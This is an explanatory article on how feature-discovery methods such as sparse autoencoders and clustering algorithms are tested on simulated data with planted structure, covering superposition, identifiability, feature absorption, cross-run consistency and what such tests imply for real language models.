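# Testing feature-discovery methods on simulated data with known structure, and what the results say about real neural networks

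## Background: clusters, features and tests with a known answer

Unsupervised learning methods look for structure in data without labels. A familiar example is cluster analysis, which sorts objects into groups. A newer one is the search for features inside neural networks. A feature is a property, such as a passage being in French, that the network is thought to represent in its internal numbers. People use both methods to find out something they do not already know, so they have no correct answers to check the results against.

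A partial remedy is to simulate data with known groups or features, run the method without giving it that structure, and check how much of the structure it finds. Statisticians have tested clustering methods this way since at least the 1980s. Since 2022, researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, have done the same with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These are small networks that break the internal state of a larger network into parts that a person may be able to interpret. Determining how far success on simulated data carries over to a real language model is harder.

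### Groups without labels

Suppose a botanist has petal and stem measurements for 300 flowers of several species. If the botanist has also recorded each flower's species, we can test a classifier (a program that assigns labels) by running it on flowers held back from training and calculating its error rate, the share it labels wrongly. A clustering algorithm sorts the flowers into groups using only the measurements. The botanist doesn't know in advance how many groups there should be, so if one algorithm finds three and another finds five, we can't tell from the measurements alone whether either is wrong.

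*A white paper on good research practices in benchmarking* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early researchers had very few theoretical guidelines for choosing a clustering algorithm, so they turned to benchmarking, the systematic comparison of methods on data. It singles out the studies that Milligan published between 1980 and 1985. Simulation suits benchmarking because a researcher who draws points from, say, three overlapping clouds knows which cloud each point came from and can count a method's errors. But that count holds only for the simulated data. A method that does well on round clouds of equal size may do badly on the shapes found in real data, such as measurements of flowers.

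### Features as directions

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. The list is often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. An activation with D numbers can be pictured as an arrow in D-dimensional space. Much interpretability work assumes that a feature is a direction in this space and that an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives a toy example in which a model outputs "prince" because its activation contains 2 units of a "royal" direction, 0.5 of a "male" one and 3 of a "young" one.

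The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron, meaning one of the numbers in the list. But many neurons appear to respond in several unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to interpret. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than dimensions. At most D directions can be perpendicular to one another in D dimensions, so the extra ones have to overlap, and overlapping features interfere.

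Two dimensions and three features are enough to see this. Let the directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 fires, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Each feature's reading is the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative readings to zero gives 2, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths even though three features share two dimensions.

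If feature 2 also fires, with strength 1, the activation becomes 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The reading for feature 2 is 0 even though it is firing, because its overlap with feature 1 cancels it. Superposition causes only small errors when few features fire at once, and the errors grow as more of them do.

The same activation shows why sparsity matters when inferring which features produced it. The three directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three to 2d₁ + d₂ doesn't change the point. For example, 3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ also gives (1.5, 0.87), so nobody can tell from the activation alone which combination produced it. Among combinations without negative strengths, 2d₁ + d₂ uses the fewest features and has the smallest total strength, 3 compared with 6 for 3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃. Choosing it assumes that features fire sparsely.

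Sparse dictionary learning is a harder problem because the directions are no longer given. An algorithm has to use a large collection of activations to infer a dictionary (the whole set of directions) and, for each activation, a short list of entries with their strengths. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* presents the problem as a game in which one player secretly picks three directions and hands over a pile of points, each built from at most two of them. The other player has to name the three directions. Clustering is the special case in which every point uses exactly one dictionary entry with its strength fixed at 1, so the entries are the centres of the groups.

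### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE does dictionary learning with a small neural network. Write a for the activation and â for the SAE's reconstruction of it. The SAE computes

f = σ(W(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

The encoder, a matrix W with the offsets b and c, turns the activation into a long list f. Each entry of f is the value of one latent, a learned unit with its own direction and its own rule for firing. The function σ sets most of these values to zero. In the simplest designs σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, as in the two-dimensional example. The decoder D then adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by its value. Every column of D is one latent's direction, so D is the learned dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce, over many activations,

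loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

Here ‖a − â‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, S(f) penalizes lists with too much activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to accuracy. Some designs add another term to keep every latent in use.

The loss falls when the reconstruction is accurate and the latents fire sparsely. It contains no term for matching planted directions, and on a real network it could not contain one. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovery of a known structure as a separate outcome from reconstruction.

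Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by two numbers that they can compute without knowing any true features. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. (On planted data the term also covers the average number of planted features active on one input; the activation 2d₁ + d₂ has two.) Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (total variance of a)

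An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would score 0. Reconstruction is generally easier when more latents can fire, so comparing two SAEs on explained variance means little unless their L0 is similar.

Several SAE variants differ mainly in how they keep f sparse. The L1 SAE, the oldest of them, sets S(f) to the sum of the absolute latent values. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this penalty also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values on each input. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k per input across a batch, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged.

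In a Matryoshka SAE, a small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as does a larger group that includes the small one, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

Matching pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They select the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder, for k steps in total. Given the three directions of the example and the activation (1.5, 0.87), the procedure first selects feature 1, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.87). It then selects feature 2, which the one-pass reading missed, because d₂ fits that remainder best. The recovered strengths are slightly wrong (1.5 and 0.75 instead of 2 and 1).

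### From toy models to language models

Researchers in this field used simulated data before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial sparse features and found that the networks could store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. Their work did not provide a way to undo superposition in a network whose features nobody had chosen in advance.

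Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried to undo superposition in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and built each activation from a few of them. To make the data more like real activations, they made some features fire more often than others and introduced correlations between features. They then trained an L1 SAE on the activations and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each original direction.

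Recovery was almost complete. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it plausible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. The result held for penalties spanning almost a factor of ten and for dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the planted one, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. The failure the team had in mind did occur when the penalty was too low. Recovery was then poor but reconstruction error was small, so the SAE would have looked successful if there had been no planted directions to compare against.

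The team also trained SAEs on their own small six-layer language model, whose true features they didn't know. They had used the planted data to work out three indirect signs of a good fit. The first was whether any latents were dead, meaning they never fired, which happened when the penalty or the dictionary was too large. The second was a range of penalties over which the reconstruction error barely changed. The third was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. However, two SAEs trained with the same loss on the same data may well share a mistake, which weakens that reasoning.

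The signs on the language model differed enough from those on the planted data that Conjecture called for more experiments to clarify them. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge returned to this difference in early 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. A replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, confirmed the original results on planted data, listed two more replications by other people, and described the update as promising "at least for extremely small models".

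Within a year, researchers were training SAEs on language models. Huben and colleagues reported latents that were easier to interpret, on average, than individual neurons, and a team at Anthropic got similar results on a one-layer model. Meanwhile, researchers continued to run tests on planted features, mostly as small experiments that each team built for its own paper.

More recent tests are larger and harder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 fire on an average input. Some features fire together more often than chance, and many form hierarchies, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The data are built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so the setting is about as favourable to SAEs as a test of this size can be. None of the SAE designs tested recovered the planted features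 perfectly.

### Where SAE research stands in late 2026

SAEs remain in wide use, but two of the laboratories that did most to develop them have moved their main effort elsewhere. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that SAEs had done worse than simpler methods on a practical task, that other groups had found similar results, and that without a ground truth of "true" features it was unclear how well SAEs worked. They doubted that a model contains a single well-defined set of true concepts for an SAE to find. They kept SAEs as one of their tools, but asked that future work study the method's basic limitations instead of trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity.

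In December 2025, the same team looked back on that period in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. However, nobody could say what a lower but still non-zero error meant, or how low the error needed to be. The team still considered SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, where a researcher does not yet know what to look for. That month Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

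In the discussion under the March 2025 post, one participant classed SAEs with clustering algorithms, as a way to make partial sense of activations rather than to discover a model's "true representational directions". Sam Marks of Anthropic agreed and described having always treated SAEs as a kind of fancy clustering. The difference matters for testing because a partly wrong dictionary can still give a researcher a few good hypotheses, but not a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

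Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs. In its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), it introduced a variant called the turn-averaged SAE and called SAEs "a valuable tool". In May it had published a different unsupervised method, the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training signal is again reconstruction, which does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Sentences are much easier to read than directions, but they need just as much checking against the network.

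On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a broader change in its priorities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. The reasons it gave concern the urgency of that work, so the change is not in itself evidence that decomposition fails.

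*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the best-known evidence for superposition in image models, and that people can read most neurons directly. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main job. The essay presents these claims as a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on the forum LessWrong, describes the work as well thought through but points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished designs.

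Readable neurons would not rule out superposition in other parts of a network. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, and the individual numbers in that total are not neurons in Cammarata's sense. Still, both the 2022 test and *SynthSAEBench* build superposition into their data. If real networks mostly lack superposition, an SAE could pass such tests by solving a problem that doesn't arise in those networks.

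## Deciding what would count as the right answer

A test on simulated data scores a method against the structure the experimenter planted. But the same data can support several sensible groupings, and the planted one isn't always the one a user needs. Statisticians studying clusters ran into this problem before interpretability researchers studying features did.

### Real groups and useful groups

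In *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), the statistician Christian Hennig separates two aims of clustering. A realist aim is to discover groups that exist whether or not anyone analyses the data, such as biological species. A constructive aim is to divide the data in a way that serves a purpose, as when a company splits its customers into segments for marketing. Van Mechelen and colleagues, who include Hennig, list the choice between these aims first among the things that characterize a clustering method, and they link the realist aim to Plato's phrase about "carving nature at its joints".

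An analyst with a realist aim still has to choose which fact counts as the right answer, although such aims look easier to test because there is a fact to get right. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, but they usually have only genetic data or body measurements. Clusters in those data may correspond to subspecies, genera or families instead. An algorithm that sorted the botanist's 300 flowers by genus would have found real groups at the wrong level.

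Even when we know exactly how the data arose, we still have to choose what counts as the right answer. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives the example of points drawn from five bell-shaped clouds. Two of the clouds share a centre, so the density of points has only four peaks. Two of those peaks have no deep valley between them, which leaves three separate dense regions. A case can be made for five clusters, four or three. The k-means algorithm, which places k centres to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centres, gives a different set of five clusters when k is five. This partition doesn't match the five clouds and looks wrong to the eye, but it is the right one for someone who wants five typical points to represent the whole data set.

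Hennig concludes that the true clustering depends on the context and the aim, and that researchers should state which kind of truth they are looking for. Some groupings are still better than others, because once analysts define a cluster, they can use the data to reject groupings that don't fit the definition. A benchmark built on the five clouds may reasonably count an answer of three clusters as an error if its designers say they are testing for recovery of the clouds.

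### Three views of what a feature is

Researchers disagree about features in a similar way. Some think that a network has a definite set of features, which a good enough method could list. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces this hope to Elhage and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 of enumerating all the features in a model, and to Olah, who in 2023 discussed checking that a model will never lie, which would require a complete list. The best current argument that such a list exists is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which proves that under certain assumptions only one efficient set of features is possible.

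Others think features come at several levels of detail, so "dog" and "golden retriever" are both correct. Matryoshka SAEs build this idea into their design, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list other designs with explicit parent and child features. The main reason for this view is feature splitting. In an example from Anthropic, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, while a larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

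A more pragmatic view is that a feature is any useful description of the activations. Sam Marks's comparison of SAEs to fancy clustering is close to this view. Paulo and Belrose hold it, and their best reason is that training an SAE a second time gives a substantially different set of latents, many of which are just as easy to interpret.

### When the dictionary grows

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and two trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

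The completeness test added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now being counted twice. The test found both kinds of latent. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. This result is compatible with there being a definite set of features, since a small dictionary has no room for all of them.

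The result on atomicity is harder to accept. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so two fire on a blue square. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, so only one fires. Since training rewards sparsity, a larger SAE may learn the combinations instead of the basic features.

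To see whether real SAEs do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts captured only 55% of the variance in the directions. Calling "blue" and "square" more basic than "blue square" also requires a prior judgement. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and see which best suits the task.

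### When training starts again

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness directly. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. (They required this of both the encoder and the decoder directions.)

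Two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared about 30%.

The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Runs might find different interpretable latents because the network has far more features than an SAE has latents, so each run picks up a different selection of real features. Alternatively, each run might divide up the same space in its own way. We can't tell which explanation is right from the percentage of shared latents.

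In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should treat consistency across runs as a standard and report it routinely. If latents disappear on retraining, researchers can't replicate findings about them and have to start interpreting again with each new SAE. In reply to the pragmatic view, they say that a useful description is more useful when its parts are stable. Their measure pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80.

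The gap between that figure and the 42% is smaller than it looks. Pairs below 0.7 still add to an average, but they don't count toward the 42%. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, which tend to agree more, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. But the two studies do disagree about designs. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK. Rarely firing latents may explain part of this, since Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many of them, which lowered the average.

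Tests on planted data show that a method can find the right features without giving consistent results across runs. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The latents matched the planted features with an average similarity of 0.95, but SAEs from different runs matched one another at only 0.77. Several latents could match one feature equally well, and the spare latents differed from run to run.

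Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found another way for this to happen. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs tended to find the plane, but the directions they learned within it varied from run to run. Something similar may happen in real networks. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, about 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents lay mostly in a lower-dimensional region that was much the same in each run.

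High consistency doesn't prove that the latents are right either. If nine colour-and-shape latents give the lowest loss, for example, every run may find the same nine. SAEs may also agree just because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in its original Gemma Scope collection. They think this probably explains why another team found such good matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers.

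Consistency is still worth measuring. If two dictionaries of the right size don't match, at least one has missed a true feature, because two that had each recovered every true feature would match. Measuring consistency also catches a failure that other checks miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, automatically written explanations of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. A latent that recurs across runs is therefore more likely to reflect something in the trained network, though it may not be one of the network's own units.

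### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg start from the linear representation hypothesis and try to make it precise enough to test. They write the representation of an input x as

f(x) = Az(x)

The columns of A are the directions of M features, and z(x) lists their strengths. At most K of the strengths are above zero on any input, and the strengths must be recoverable from f(x) alone. Every combination of K features is also assumed to occur, with enough variety in the strengths. A proof from these assumptions shows that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some inputs. Atomic features are the entries of A, the one efficient dictionary.

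The colours and shapes example shows why the assumption about strengths matters. A single "blue square" latent fixes the ratio between the strengths of blue and square. If the two strengths vary independently, nine such latents can't describe every input exactly, so the six basic features are the better description. The proof doesn't establish whether real networks satisfy its assumptions.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues also derive that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature should recover the most common ones if its sparsity is set appropriately. This result predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different data will share the features that are common in both datasets, and that large enough SAEs will recover both general features and the specific ones that fall under them.

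They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, again at 0.7, in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. The two largest sizes of SAE recovered both general and specific features best. One latent, for text beginning with "a", faded at medium sizes, as feature splitting would suggest, but came back in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest.

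Peng and colleagues explain the latents of small SAEs as mixtures of simpler latents found in large ones, whereas Leask and colleagues explain the latents of large SAEs as compounds of simpler latents found in small ones. For example, one of Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs had a latent that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, and their largest SAE had separate latents for these. Peng and colleagues suspect that compounds appear in large SAEs when too few latents can fire at once. The SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had an L0 of about 35 to 44 at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised theirs from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on GPT-2 with less sparse SAEs would be a good test of which explanation is right.

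The results make a definite set of features more plausible than the earlier studies suggested, but they don't prove that one exists. Biases in the training method could also produce directions that persist across sizes, and about 30% of the directions did not persist. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the residual stream.

### What each view requires of a benchmark

If a network has a definite set of features, a benchmark should plant such a set and measure how much of it a method recovers. Its designers must also check that the planted data allow only one answer. Even then, it may be wrong to score directions alone. Peng and colleagues point out that when a specific feature fires only alongside a general one, a dictionary can subtract some of the general direction from the specific one and compensate by raising the general feature's strength. The sum stays the same,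 and each feature still fires on the same inputs. A benchmark with hierarchies should therefore check when latents fire as well as their directions.

If features come at several levels of generality, the benchmark needs planted features at each level and a clear statement of which level each score measures. Suppose the planted features include "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". An SAE that finds every breed but nothing more general has done well at one level and failed at the other two. A single average score would hide this difference. Dictionary size also matters, since we shouldn't expect 500 latents to cover 10,000 breeds.

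If a feature is whatever description is useful, the benchmark should measure how much a method helps with a task, such as predicting a label or finding out why a model misbehaves, and compare it with simpler methods on the same task. Recovering the planted set is no longer the goal, but simulated data can still help. An experimenter could plant a feature that causes some outcome and test whether people find the cause faster with the SAE than without it. An SAE that splits that feature into three readable latents might do very well on this test, even though it would score lower on recovery.

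## Checking that the data can reveal the answer

A method can fail a test on planted data for three reasons. The data may not determine the planted dictionary. If they do, a different dictionary may still have a lower training loss. If the planted dictionary has the lowest loss, training may still not reach it. The recovery score is low in all three cases, but the first may require new data, the second a new loss and the third better training.

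### When the data allow only one dictionary

Statisticians call a structure identifiable if it is the only one that could have produced the data. A dictionary counts as identifiable if it is unique up to order and scale. The activations stay the same if we reorder the features, or if we double the length of a direction and halve its strengths.

Without further assumptions, no dictionary is identifiable. Write an activation as a = Dz, where the columns of D are the planted directions and z lists their strengths. For any invertible matrix M,

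Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM with the strengths M⁻¹z produces exactly the same data, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out. (A similar freedom lies behind an impossibility theorem in research on disentanglement, which tries to separate the independent factors behind a dataset.) Sparsity can remove the freedom, because most choices of M turn a list with a few active features into a list with many.

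Sparsity can do this only if the directions differ enough that two different lists with at most k active features each never give the same activation. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it is enough that no combination of 2k or fewer directions with nonzero weights adds up to zero. The three directions at 120 degrees from the two-dimensional example fail this condition for k = 2 because they sum to zero. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₃, which each use two features. We can exclude d₁ − d₃ only by ruling out negative strengths.

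The data also have to be sparse and varied. Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that only one dictionary, up to order and scale, can explain the data with k features per sample if the directions meet the condition above and every set of k features appears in enough samples with varied strengths. Peng and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory of atomic features. No large benchmark can cover every set. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features out of 16, but more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 34 out of 16,384, as in *SynthSAEBench*.

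Other results need far fewer samples, but they assume more, and their sample counts don't cover superposition. Spielman, Wang and Wright showed in 2012 that roughly n log n samples determine the answer if there are n directions in n dimensions and the strengths are sparse and random. In 2010, Gribonval and Schnass had obtained a similar sample count for n directions that overlap little, but they showed only that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute strengths). Small changes to the dictionary raise this sum, but a very different dictionary might still have a lower one.

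The simplest failure of identifiability occurs when two features always fire together at fixed strengths. If A and B both have strength 1 whenever either fires, the data contain their sum but never one without the other. A single direction along A + B explains the data as well as the two planted directions do, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish A from B. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without additional assumptions. A benchmark that marked a single latent for A + B as an error would penalise a reasonable inference.

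Varying the two strengths independently is not always enough to fix this. If both strengths always lie between 1 and 2, the activations fill a patch of the plane spanned by A and B, but many other pairs of directions can also describe that patch with two active features. The data must include some inputs where A fires without B and others where B fires without A. Before training, an experimenter can therefore count how often each planted feature fires without each of the others.

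### When another dictionary has a lower loss

Hierarchies violate this condition in one direction, because the specific feature never fires without the general one. Let A and B be perpendicular unit vectors, each with strength 1 when it fires, and let B fire only when A does. For example, A could stand for "dog" and B for whatever distinguishes golden retrievers from other dogs. Assume the SAE's offset b is zero. The table compares the L1 penalty for the planted dictionary and for an alternative that replaces B with the unit vector along A + B.

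| Input | Planted dictionary: A and B | Alternative: A and (A + B)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them, and the alternative has the lower penalty. No dictionary of any size can reconstruct the inputs perfectly with a lower one. When all directions have length 1, the L1 penalty for an exact reconstruction can't be less than the length of the activation, and the alternative's penalties equal the two lengths here, 1 and 1.41. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the method would therefore not recover the planted answer.

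Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that the best two-latent dictionary for a nested pair consists of the parent and the joint direction. However, the SAEs that Plascencia trained on many such pairs did not learn this dictionary.

The alternative dictionary produces absorption. Its first latent points exactly along A but fires only when A occurs without B. When both features are present, only the second latent fires. Anyone using a "dog" latent of this kind to detect dogs would miss every golden retriever. A one-step encoder can implement this. The first latent takes the inner product of the activation with A − B, which is 1 on A alone and 0 on A + B. The second takes the inner product with √2B, which is 0 on A alone and 1.41 on A + B.

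Varying the strengths does not remove the problem. Suppose A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.5. The planted dictionary then has an L1 penalty of 1.5. The alternative dictionary represents the same activation as 0.5A + 0.5(A + B), with a penalty of 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21. Both now use two latents, so a rule that only counts active latents, as in a TopK SAE, doesn't favor either one. Inputs with B alone would distinguish the two dictionaries, but then B would no longer be nested under A. The designer of a benchmark with hierarchies has to decide whether a latent for "golden retriever" may include the "dog" direction, because the data may not rule it out.

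Mixing can also occur without a sparsity penalty. Suppose half of the inputs contain A alone and half contain both features, but the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points along A, it reconstructs the first half perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second half, for an average of 0.5. The best direction is about 0.85A + 0.53B, which reduces the average error to 0.19. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described this effect in 2025 and called it hedging. It arises when features are correlated and the SAE has fewer latents than features. If A and B never fired together, the best single latent would point along the more common feature.

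A wrong L0 has a similar effect. Suppose a TopK SAE has two latents for the same data, but only one can fire at a time. The planted L0 is 1.5, since half of the inputs contain only A and half contain both A and B. With the planted dictionary, the SAE would have to drop one feature whenever both were present, giving an average error of 0.5. With A and (A + B)/√2 as its dictionary, it would make no error, so training should favour the mixed direction.

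Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) that a low L0 causes mixing in correlated features generally. They found that an L0 above the true value also causes mixing, because the SAE can then reconstruct activations from many combinations of latents. This fits Conjecture's 2022 result that recovery was poor when the sparsity penalty was too low. A test at a single arbitrary L0 may therefore measure how well someone chose L0 rather than how good the SAE design is.

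### Independent features can also cause trouble

Features that fire independently avoid absorption, but an SAE may still get their strengths wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder and has no offsets or L1 penalty. It assumes that all features fire independently with the same probability, and that overlapping directions point partly away from one another. Under the stronger assumption that those directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the paper proves that the planted dictionary is one of the best solutions. However, this dictionary often gives the wrong latent values.

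One of their examples uses a triangle of directions like the one above. The planted strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE's latents have the values 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this error is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation as the planted ones. But the SAE's values don't match this sparser set either, and they don't reconstruct the activation.

Cui and colleagues proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input with any active feature almost always has just one. The overlaps then cause no errors, because every other latent gets a reading of zero or less, which the ReLU sets to zero. Their conclusion that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features is therefore about strengths as well as directions, and a score based only on directions could still be perfect in the triangle example.

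To fix this, Cui and colleagues changed the SAE's reconstruction loss so that errors count less in activation dimensions that mix many features. Nobody can observe this mixing directly in a real network, so they used variance as a proxy, treating higher variance as a sign of less mixing. In tests with 200 planted features, the reweighted SAE recovered feature strengths with less error when features fired often, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as before. On Pythia-160M, an automatic interpretability score rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, but this is weaker evidence of recovery than the test with planted features.

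### Inferring which features fired

Even someone who knows the dictionary exactly still has to work out which features are active in each activation. This is the subject of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from a small number of measurements. A common rule of thumb is that if k out of m features are active, recovering their strengths takes roughly

2k ln(m/k) dimensions

For the 34 active features out of 16,384 in *SynthSAEBench*, the rule gives about 420 dimensions, below the 768 available. For 100 active features out of a million, it gives about 1,840, or about 920 if we leave out the factor of 2, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues do. Both figures are well below 4,096, a typical number of activation dimensions in a language model.

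The rule assumes that the directions are known and behave like random ones, at most k features are active, and noise is low. It also assumes a method that searches for the best sparse list separately for each activation. The factor of 2 comes from results for random Gaussian directions and L1 minimisation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that the exact constant is not known in general, and uses k ln(m/k) as its unit. Anyone using a benchmark close to the limit should therefore check it by running a solver that is given the planted dictionary.

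In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues interpret this kind of bound as a limit on how much superposition is possible. If 1% of features fire on each input, the rule of thumb allows about 8,300 features in 768 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubles that number if the share that fires stays the same.

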